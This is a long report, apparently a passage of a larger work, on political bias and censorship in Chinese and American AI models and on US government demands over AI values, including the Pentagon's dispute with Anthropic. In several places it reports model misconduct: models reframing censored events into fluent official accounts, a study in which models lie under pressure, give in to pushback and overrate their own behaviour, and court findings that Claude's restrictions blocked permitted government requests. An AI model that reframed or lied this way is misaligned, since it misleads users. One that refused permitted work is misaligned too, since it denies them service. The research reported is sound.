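Reframing appeared in 16% of responses to Chinese prompts and 6% of responses to English ones. Every model reframed more in Chinese, including the two from outside China. Reframing was also much more common when the models received a name (37%) than a picture of the same subject (10%). This may be partly because they did not recognise some of the pictures, although recognition did not require much detail. When the models saw only a silhouette made from a photograph of the 1989 hunger strike, 9 of 54 responses still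 followed the official account.

Four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models show the move away from refusal most clearly.

| Model | Refused (%) | Reframed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6 | 33.0 |

The answers also became about four times as long. With only four models, the trend is not statistically conclusive. The later models were also larger, and Qwen3.5 had a different design. But Frank found something similar when he put 16 sensitive questions to Qwen models in Chinese. Qwen3-8B refused four, while two small Qwen3.5 models refused none. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (government talking points). The Qwen3.5 models averaged 5 on these questions and about 1 on matching questions about other countries.

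Users can see a refusal and look for the information elsewhere, but a fluent, wrong description of a photograph gives them no sign that they should. Pan and Xu write that people who already know about a censored event may ask about it only to test the chatbot, while those who know little are more likely to rely on the answer.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

A Chinese model might follow the government's account because of its training data, its fine-tuning or a filter added by the company that runs it. Researchers try to separate these causes by changing the language or subject of a question, or by running open-weight models themselves.

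Training data can produce some of the effect without any order from a regulator. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about Chinese politics in Chinese and English, then showed the answers, translated into one language, to nine research assistants. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was about 50%, the rate expected by chance. OpenAI did not need the Chinese government's approval for GPT-3.5, so its training data is a more likely explanation than Chinese regulation. The researchers also studied 37 countries that each have a language spoken mainly there. They found that the less free a country's press was, the more the models' answers favoured its government when the question was in the local language rather than English.

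Pan and Xu used language to test whether training data explains refusals. If it were the main cause, they reasoned, a model should refuse much more in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. This is evidence against training data as the whole explanation, but the comparison has two weaknesses. What a model learns in one language can affect its answers in others, as Waight and colleagues found when they trained Llama 2 on Chinese state news. Fine-tuning can also have different effects in different languages. GLM-Z1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered all 32 of Frank's sensitive questions in English but refused some in Chinese. Yang and colleagues found that language mattered about as much as a model's origin, and concluded that comparing languages could not separate the effects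 of training data from those of fine-tuning.

Comparing responses on more and less sensitive subjects helps to test other explanations. The gap between Chinese and American models was smaller on Pan and Xu's 30 less sensitive topics. Yang and colleagues found that Chinese models reframed 18% of responses about sensitive images and the other models 6%, compared with 3.5% and 0.4% for less sensitive images. If the Chinese models were just less capable, or built for customers with different tastes, the gap should have been more similar across subjects. Training data could still be a cause, because state media is also most common in text about political leaders and institutions.

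The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested, which refused least among the Chinese models, came out before China's generative AI rules took effect in August 2023. That timing may help explain its lower refusal rate, but it is only one model, and its university origins may also have made it less restrictive.

When a researcher runs a model's open weights on their own computer, any restrictions that remain must come from the model, not from a filter in the developer's app. Liu and colleagues could not tell the two apart for the leading Chinese models, because they used the companies' online services and counted a block by the service as a refusal.

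Access to the weights also lets researchers change a model and observe the effect, as Frank did when he removed the internal signal for political sensitivity. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a search for internal features that one model has and another lacks. The search found a feature linked to agreement with the Chinese government in both Qwen3 and a DeepSeek-R1 model. The researchers then designed a test that strengthens or weakens the feature while the model answers 30 questions about subjects such as Tiananmen and Taiwan.

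Two of Zhipu's models, GLM-4 and GLM-Z1, provide more direct evidence about fine-tuning because they share an architecture but were fine-tuned differently. On Frank's five-point scale, GLM-4's answers in Chinese averaged 1.1, close to neutral, while GLM-Z1's averaged 3.8. This suggests that fine-tuning can change how strongly a model follows the official account, although it does not show that Zhipu intended the change.

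Researchers cannot tell from the weights alone which stage of training produced a behaviour. They could learn more by training a large model twice, once with state media in the data and once without, and fine-tuning both versions in the same way. Waight and colleagues considered it too expensive to train many models from scratch on different data, so they gave an existing model extra training. Commercial developers have the resources and records to investigate further, but they rarely publish enough for others to check.

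Identifying the stage would not prove that the law caused the behaviour. Pan and Xu, Liu and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all caution that their studies don't prove this either. Chinese models also differ from one another under the same law. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and found a division between Chinese models aimed at international users and those aimed at domestic ones. A company's choice of market may matter as well as its nationality.

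The cause of a refusal matters to a foreign government or company that wants to use a Chinese model. Such a user can avoid the developer's filter and can retrain a model that fine-tuning has restricted. A model that learned mainly from official accounts is harder to correct, because someone has to supply the missing information.

### Testing for more than refusals

Qwen3.5 would score better than Qwen2 under a common standard that limited only political refusals, even though Qwen3.5 reframed far more answers. Chinese and American developers could both meet such a standard while their models gave incompatible accounts of the same event. China's national standard already limits refusals, so a low refusal rate is compatible with political control.

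Yang and colleagues found that a program that looked for typical refusal phrases caught 73% of refusals but fewer than 5% of reframed answers. Three automatic detectors based on wording and length, used together, still missed more than 83% of reframed answers. Liu and colleagues found that refusal rates are also a poor guide to how well a restriction holds up when users reword their requests.

Measuring reframing requires judgement. Yang and colleagues listed the facts that a faithful answer about each image should contain, and used Claude Opus 4.7 to label every response. Claude found fewer than half of the reframed answers that a majority of three human experts identified in a sample, so the true rates are probably higher than the reported ones. But the experts agreed much less about reframing than about refusals. Chinese models reframed about three times as often as the others according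 to Claude's labels, but about 1.6 times as often according to GPT-5.5's labels and the human ones. In Frank's study, by contrast, AI judges reported two to three times as much political evasion as human raters did.

An international test would also need agreement on the facts. A Chinese regulator would not accept the list that Yang and colleagues used for Xinjiang or Taiwan. The paired requests in the study by Liu and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they compare a model's treatment of one country with its treatment of another. Two governments could run that test without agreeing about what happened in 1989. A rule requiring equal treatment would be difficult for China to accept, and the American models in the study would fail it too. Such a rule would also work better for petitions than for history, since a petition in Beijing has a close equivalent in Toronto, but the killings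 around Tiananmen Square have no exact equivalent elsewhere.

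## Surveys of the moral values of Chinese and American models

Chinese models refuse or reframe questions about Chinese politics more often than American ones do, but the first large-scale test found almost no sign that the difference extends to general morality, such as views on family, fairness and loyalty. People who speak of "Chinese" and "American" values in AI often assume that it does. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, December 2025) gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared their answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. Models from both countries answered more like Americans than like Chinese people.

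### The questionnaires and the models

Respondents to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0 rate from 1 to 5 how well each of 36 statements describes them. The statements cover care for others, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute), loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity of body and spirit. The human answers came from 517 Chinese and 515 American participants.

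Haslett and colleagues used 19 questions from the World Values Survey, a much broader international poll. The questions ask how far actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are justifiable, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The data included answers from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people. The researchers left out other parts of the survey, partly because the data had no Chinese answers to some questions, including those about political regimes.

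The Chinese models included versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, Ernie and GLM, and the American ones came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The newest dated from mid-2025. The researchers gave each model every questionnaire in English and in Chinese, with instructions that identified the model as Chinese, identified it as American, or did not mention nationality. They repeated every combination 20 times and averaged the answers.

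### How the distance is calculated

Some people give high ratings to everything, so the researchers first adjusted for each respondent's rating habits. They subtracted the respondent's average rating from each answer and divided the result by the spread of that respondent's answers. They then compared each model with each person using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of answers have the same pattern, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

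The example below uses invented ratings for four of the 19 actions. The figure in brackets is the rating minus that respondent's own average.

| Action | Model | American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 7 (+2) | 7 (+3) | 5 (+2) |
| Homosexuality | 9 (+4) | 6 (+2) | 2 (−1) |
| Corporal punishment | 3 (−2) | 2 (−2) | 4 (+1) |
| Terrorism | 1 (−4) | 1 (−3) | 1 (−2) |

On homosexuality, multiplying the model's +4 by the American's +2 gives 8, while multiplying it by the Chinese respondent's −1 gives −4. The products for all four actions add up to 30 for the American and 6 for the Chinese respondent. The last step is to divide each total by the lengths of the two lists multiplied together, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared figures. This gives 30 ÷ 32.2 = 0.93 for the American and 6 ÷ 20 = 0.30 for the Chinese respondent. (Dividing by the spread first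 doesn't change the result.)

The researchers deleted items to find out which subjects made the models look American. Leaving out homosexuality would raise the model's similarity to the Chinese respondent from 0.30 to 0.68.

The similarity does not depend on how strict a respondent is overall. If the Chinese respondent had rated all four actions two points higher, the similarity would still be 0.30.

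### How American the answers were

On the World Values Survey questions, the models' average similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than to Chinese people. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models than for the American ones. On the moral foundations questionnaire, the gap was about 0.18 and did not detectably differ between Chinese and American models.

Five models, three of them American, refused to answer some World Values Survey questions, for example on abortion, in all 20 attempts. The main result for that survey therefore comes from 15 models.

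Prompting in Chinese only slightly reduced the models' greater similarity to Americans than to Chinese people. When the questionnaire was in the language of the respondents' country, similarity rose by about 0.04 on the World Values Survey and 0.02 on the other questionnaire. Switching from English to Chinese makes a model's answers more similar to Chinese people's and less similar to Americans', so it narrows the gap by about twice those amounts, which is less than a third of the gap on either questionnaire. Telling a model that it was Chinese had about the same effect as changing the language.

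The moral foundations result should be read with some caution because the Chinese participants disagreed with one another a great deal. Their average answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people, so a model's being closer to Americans doesn't by itself show that it is un-Chinese. However, Haslett and colleagues found that all 20 models leaned towards Americans more strongly than the Chinese average did. The models did not resemble individual people very closely on this questionnaire, with an average similarity of only about 0.21 across both countries and all versions of the prompt.

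Statements about caring for others accounted for about a third of the American lead on the moral foundations questionnaire. Americans and the models rated these statements highest, while Chinese participants gave them average ratings. On the World Values Survey, the models and the Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than Chinese people, and less accepting of corporal punishment and claiming government benefits improperly. The Chinese models were, on average, slightly more accepting of homosexuality than the American ones.

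Developers publish too little about their training for anyone to be sure of the cause. Haslett and colleagues suggest that models learn English speakers' values because about half the text on the web is in English. Some Chinese developers may also have trained on the output of American models, as OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing. Fine-tuning could add to the effect, since developers in both countries commonly train models to be harmless, and avoiding harm is close to the questionnaire's category of care.

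### The same policy with different endorsers

*Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, July 2026) indirectly tested how models judge foreign governments, which the two questionnaires had not asked about. It used two uncontroversial proposals: a shared digital platform for customs paperwork and a shared platform for reporting cyberattacks. Each description ended by naming the United States, the European Union, China or Russia as a supporter of the policy. Four models rated their support from 0 to 100, ten times for each combination of policy and endorser. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment, asking for a short reason with each score, for a total of 640 ratings.

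The table gives the average scores for the two policies together. The first number in each cell is the score without a reason, and the second is the score with one.

| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 / 82.2 | 78.6 / 82.5 | 66.6 / 70.2 | 63.2 / 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0 / 72.0 | 72.0 / 72.0 | 54.5 / 53.9 | 56.9 / 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 / 85.0 | 83.0 / 81.2 | 49.9 / 69.2 | 36.2 / 52.2 |
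| DeepSeek Chat | 85.2 / 74.8 | 83.5 / 74.5 | 84.8 / 61.5 | 81.0 / 47.8 |

When no reason was given, the three American models scored policies with a Western endorser about 15, 16 and 41 points higher than those with a Chinese or Russian one. Claude's gap also varied by subject: it scored the customs platform 8 points lower with Chinese support than with American support, and the cyberattack platform about 27 points lower.

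DeepSeek gave policies almost the same score whichever of the four endorsers backed them, until it had to explain the score. It then gave every policy a lower score, with by far the largest drops for those with Chinese or Russian support. In this setting, the Chinese model's reasons included a common Western concern about sharing data with China.

A lower score can be reasonable, because countries might well refuse to join a security platform that Russia supports. But someone using a model to assess policies may get scores that depend on the endorser without having asked for this or being told. The experiment had no version without an endorser, so it can't show whether the models penalised China and Russia or gave extra credit to the United States and Europe. The exact figures are also uncertain, because there were only two policies and ten runs for each combination.

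A larger experiment suggests that a lower score for a Chinese source can have opposite causes. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and the French company Mistral, rate short statements on 24 social and political topics, collecting 192,000 ratings. When the source was hidden, the models' agreement with the statements averaged more than 90%, whichever model had written them. Attributing the same statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models, most of all in DeepSeek's.

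One statement called for recognition of Taiwan as an independent state. DeepSeek gave it 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China", saying that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. This drop reflected the Chinese government's position, unlike the concerns DeepSeek raised about data sharing in Chupilkin's experiment, which reflected distrust of that government.

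### Descriptions of political figures

Buyl and colleagues found clearer differences between countries by asking models about political figures. They first released their study in October 2024 and published it in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026. They asked each model to describe a political figure, as an ordinary user might. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked how favourable the writer seemed towards that person. They avoided asking models for opinions because small changes in the wording of such questions can change the answers.

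Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English differed most on Chinese politics and China's allies. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models were mostly more favourable to leaders of China, Russia, North Korea and the Soviet Union. This comparison does not separate the effect of the language from that of the model's maker, but the study also found differences between models from different regions when it averaged over languages.

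American models also differed from one another. Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with equality, inclusion and the environment, while xAI's Grok preferred those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Because each model judged its own descriptions of the figures, some of the differences may come from how the models read the descriptions rather than how they wrote them.

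### Why the results can all be true

The moral survey covered subjects such as divorce and care for others, while the largest differences in the study of political figures were over Chinese dissidents and authoritarian leaders. A developer can produce both results by training a model on much the same text as its foreign competitors use and then adding political restrictions. Chinese rules encourage this, because the national standard restricts particular content and does not test a model's general morals.

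*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) provides evidence for the second step. The study tested seven open-weight models before and after fine-tuning. Each model was given stories about disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and had to choose which country had acted more justifiably. Before fine-tuning, six of the seven showed little preference between countries. Afterwards, the three Western models had moved against China and three of the four Chinese models towards it.

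Only Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 ended up clearly favouring China, with odds of about 18 to 1. Its preference was as strong on average in disputes about matters such as airspace and trade as in more political ones. The addition was therefore limited to China but extended well beyond a list of banned topics.

This evidence is limited because the models were small and a pattern in six out of seven could be due to chance. The models may also have had preferences before fine-tuning that the test did not reveal, and the earlier experiment with Chinese state news showed that training text can change political answers too. Bladon and Bent could not tell whether any company had intended the change. None of these studies gave the same models both a general moral survey and a test on Chinese politics, so the combined explanation is plausible but unproven.

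### Whether questionnaires predict conduct

A more basic objection is that a model's answers to a questionnaire may be poor evidence of its values. Two questionnaires can give conflicting results for the same model. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with claims from an online debating site, such as that governments should ban unpaid internships. They concluded that the models followed the values of their own countries. Qwen2.5-72B closely matched Chinese values in this test, although it was among the models that answered more like Americans in the twenty-model survey.

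Part of the disagreement comes from the method. To compare the two countries, Negru and colleagues kept only the claims on which the Chinese and American models differed, which was bound to make the groups look further apart. When they used all the claims, DeepSeek often resembled the American models.

The format of a question can affect a model's answer as much as its subject does. When Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reversed the order of the answer options in an opinion survey or asked for a number instead of words, the models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries. In another test, GPT-4o appeared to value lives in some countries more than in others when it had to choose, but it rated them all equally once the researchers added a neutral option. Haslett and colleagues repeated their questions 20 times,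 which averages out random variation but doesn't protect against effects of wording or format.

Questionnaires are also a poor guide to what models write for users. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) ranked the values that eight open-weight models expressed in questionnaires and compared each model's ranking with the kinds of reply it was most likely to give to real users' requests. Two questionnaires about values had a correlation of 0.74 with each other (1 would be perfect agreement) but only about 0.3 with the likely replies. The study found that questionnaire items make it obvious which value they are testing, so a model can give the socially approved answer. Giving the models a persona changed their questionnaire answers in human-like ways but did not have the same effect on their likely replies. Telling a model that it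 is Chinese may therefore have even less effect in ordinary use than it did in the twenty-model survey.

Other evidence is more favourable to asking models about their values. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the choices they made in written dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation was about 0.2 when it had to choose one value in every abstract comparison. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "depends" or "equal preference", because this removed the comparisons on which it had no firm view. But when models could also give such answers in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. Choices in written dilemmas are also only indirect evidence of how models behave.

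The most direct test of conduct is *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), which used newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It asked the models to predict how often they would, for example, give in to a user's pushback, lie under pressure or break a rule, then measured how often they did. The correlation between prediction and behavior was 0.04, close to zero. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions, but their predictions were just as accurate when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general". The models also described themselves as better behaved than such agents.

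These tests concern specific behaviour, not general morals, but they suggest another reason why the Chinese and American models gave similar answers. The models may follow a similar standard for how a good AI assistant should answer moral questions, even if they behave differently when doing actual tasks. A government would learn more about a foreign model's values by testing it on the tasks it will do and changing only the country named in them.

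## US government demands on the values of AI models

In the United States, companies choose the values they train into their models, and no law requires a chatbot to pass a political test before the public can use it. The federal government has tried to influence those choices mainly as a customer. Since 2025 it has demanded that the models agencies buy be ideologically neutral and that the military be free to use them for any lawful purpose.

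### What the companies have written down

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document that describes how their models should behave, and use it in training. Anthropic calls its document a constitution and published a much longer version in January 2026. The constitution compares the position of Anthropic's model, Claude, to that of a judge or civil servant who serves people of every political view. On questions where reasonable people disagree, such as the ethics of abortion, Claude should by default give balanced information, use neutral terms and keep its opinions to itself. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if some people dislike the answer. OpenAI's Model Spec has similar rules. OpenAI's models should take an objective point of view by default, describe the main positions fairly and not steer users towards an agenda.

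Both companies also limit how far their models can help people abuse power. Anthropic reasons that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI could replace them. It therefore wants Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power this way, even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone gained it by a fair process, whether courts, elections and a free press can still check it, and whether its holder acts openly. OpenAI rules out using its models for persecution, mass surveillance or weakening participation in civic life.

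These rules are even-handed between parties within a democracy, but not between political systems. The Chinese Communist Party would fail Anthropic's test of legitimacy. The documents also allow exceptions. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company says some specialised models don't fully fit it.

### The order on "woke" AI

President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. The order describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as one of the most destructive ideologies that developers build into AI. One of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including America's founders.

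The order sets two principles for large language models that the government buys. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, giving priority to historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means a model must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company could therefore argue that it may keep a contested value if it makes that value public.

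The order applies only to federal purchases. Under it, the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). When he signed it, Trump nonetheless encouraged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology.

The White House had published its AI Action Plan earlier that day. The plan also recommended that the government buy only from developers whose models are free of "top-down ideological bias". Beyond purchasing, it proposed removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from a federal risk management framework, which private companies use voluntarily, and testing Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions.

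### What vendors must disclose

The White House budget office turned the two principles into contract terms in December 2025. Under the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), an agency must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

- the policy on acceptable uses
- a summary of the model, the system or its data, which often covers training, known risks and test scores
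- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency that wants more assurance can ask about the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests. It can also ask what training took place abroad and whether the developer changed the model to comply with a foreign government's rules. A truthful answer from a Chinese developer would reveal the changes it made to meet China's content standard. Agencies should avoid asking for the model's weights where they can.

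Under the memorandum, agencies should make these terms a condition of payment. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract for default, and the order makes the vendor pay for removing the model. Unlike China's standard, the memorandum contains no question bank or pass mark, and each agency decides what counts as a violation.

The memorandum also has large gaps. It is not binding for national security systems, although the budget office encourages agencies to apply it there. It does not require the contract terms for models that agencies obtain under a free open-source licence. The budget office asks agencies only to check those models before use.

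Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Digital Policy Alert lists the memorandum as in force from that date until 11 December 2027, when it lapses unless the budget office renews it. Agencies must include the terms in new contracts. They need to add them to existing contracts only where practicable, and at the latest before extending them, so the change reaches many models slowly. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal publication Lawfare, criticised the weak scrutiny of existing contracts and the reliance on vendors to evaluate themselves.

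The Pentagon adopted a broader policy in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to develop benchmarks for "model objectivity" and to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. The contract requirement led to the government's most serious dispute with an AI company that year, in which the government did not rely on the neutrality order.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

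Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than its other customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that these prohibitions were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means to enforce the limits. Testing Claude's answers would not have revealed these limits, so a developer's values can also affect an AI system through a usage policy.

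Anthropic gave different reasons for its limits on surveillance and weapons. It argued that surveillance law predates AI and does not address the scale at which AI can analyse data about Americans, so a use could be legal and still unacceptable. Its objection on weapons was mostly that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal attacks without human control, and that a mistake could be grave. Better technology could resolve the objection on weapons but not the one on surveillance.

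The Pentagon replied that elected leaders and the law should set the limits on military operations. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors did not raise them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, on the ground that Claude was essential to national security.

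Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even outside defence. Within hours, OpenAI, whose own principles rule out mass surveillance, announced an agreement with the Pentagon. In a leaked memorandum, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater".

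Officials put the security case in writing on 2 March, when Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the case linked the questions to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

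During the lawsuit, Anthropic refuted the fear of a remote shutdown by showing that it could not reach, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral judgments into the next version. This risk is harder to dismiss, because testers can miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. But it applies to every developer whose models the Pentagon buys, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other "black box" models. The only difference the government cited was that it no longer trusted Anthropic.

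### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. The American Enterprise Institute explains that this is partly why the results differed.

The older law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic did not meet that definition. She also found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a chance to respond first. Part of her evidence was that Michael had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal the day after Hegseth formally declared the company a risk. Agencies were also discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model, which made little sense if they feared sabotage.

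Lin set aside the designation and Hegseth's ban on business with contractors, and barred agencies from carrying out Trump's directive. She did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's terms, and she did not decide whether the two limits were wise.

The second law, from 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority assumed that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny. The lack of a remote switch did not matter, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that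 the court also noted several occasions when built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

The two courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulation.

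The majority's reading could affect any developer that trains a model to refuse requests, because fine-tuning changes what a model will do and every refusal denies the user some function. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought that "manipulate" should cover only deliberate and deceptive subversion. Otherwise, she warned, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

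Claude therefore remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain under the 2018 law, although the other designation is no longer in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse expects the full court to rehear it, since the court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

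### Comparison with Chinese practice

The neutrality order and the action against Anthropic differ so much that they need separate columns.

| | Neutrality order | Action against Anthropic | Chinese content rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reach | Language models that federal agencies buy, except for national security systems | The Pentagon's supply chain; at first also all federal agencies and all business with military contractors | Services for the mainland public |
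| Penalty | Loss of the contract and removal costs | Exclusion from defence work | No public launch, or suspension of the service |
| Judicial review | Independent courts | Independent courts, with conflicting rulings | Courts under Communist Party leadership, which can hear challenges to individual decisions but not to the rules |
| Freedom to offer a non-compliant model | Legal for all other customers | Legal outside the Pentagon's supply chain | Legal only for internal use or customers abroad |

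The widest gap is in the last row. An American company can ignore the neutrality order, give up federal contracts and still offer the same chatbot to everyone else, while a Chinese company that ignores the content rules loses the whole domestic public market.

Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing business with Anthropic would have narrowed this gap considerably. Many large companies do some work for the military and would have had to choose between that work and Anthropic. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Lin's court blocked the measures within a month, which has so far kept them from acting as a general market restriction.

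Judicial review was slower and less certain than the table suggests. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a government contract. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court, as quoted by Clearinghouse, weighed one company's financial losses against judicial interference with military technology "during an active military conflict". A company that needs government work may give in before a court rules.

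In both the United States and China, unclear criteria can push companies to concede more than the written rules require. American trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared being penalized, like Anthropic, without prior findings or process.

### Ideological control or a buyer's terms

Critics see the neutrality order as an attempt to control ideas. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute in New York, argued that it would promote censorship, reduce access to information and make AI less reliable. The order is hard to call neutral because it singles out one side's ideology. It treats "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as examples of ideological content, although researchers study both empirically. A developer that wants federal contracts might avoid these subjects or train its model to doubt them.

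The effect could also spread beyond government. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, the federal government is the world's largest purchaser. Maintaining separate versions of a model is expensive, so a company might change the one it sells to everybody.

Supporters answer that the government, like any buyer, may choose what to buy. A tax office may want a chatbot that explains tax law without political commentary, just as it may require this of its staff. The order leaves companies free to sell other models elsewhere and to meet its requirements largely through disclosure. In the Anthropic case, according to Lawfare, the government similarly argued that it had acted as a contracting party, not a regulator. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its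 business, but argues that a vendor of critical military technology should not keep control over lawful uses of it.

The reply is convincing for the product that the government buys, but weaker when the government uses its contracts to change what a company does for other customers. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in 2013, when it held that the government could not require groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in order to receive money to fight AIDS. The government could choose what to fund, but could not use the funding to dictate the groups' beliefs. Lin likewise distinguished choosing a vendor from punishing one, and held that the ban on Anthropic used the state's power over everyone, not just its power as a customer.

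By that test, the order is defensible if it governs only the version of a model that an agency receives. Companies can supply a separate version for government, as Anthropic did when it built Claude Gov for national security users. The order would be harder to defend if agencies rejected a vendor because of the answers its chatbot gave to the public.

### How to measure neutrality

The order's critics, like the officials who apply it, need a way to tell whether a model is neutral. One method is to give a model matching requests from opposite sides, such as a request for an essay supporting stricter gun laws and another for an essay opposing them, and compare the quality of the answers. The budget office gives such prompt pairs as an example of a bias test. Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025, using 1,350 pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored as even-handed in 94% of them, Google's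 Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89%.

A month earlier, OpenAI had estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. The two results are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counted failures among political requests, while OpenAI's estimate covered all of ChatGPT's answers, most of which have nothing to do with politics. An agency that received only one of these numbers from a vendor could easily misread it.

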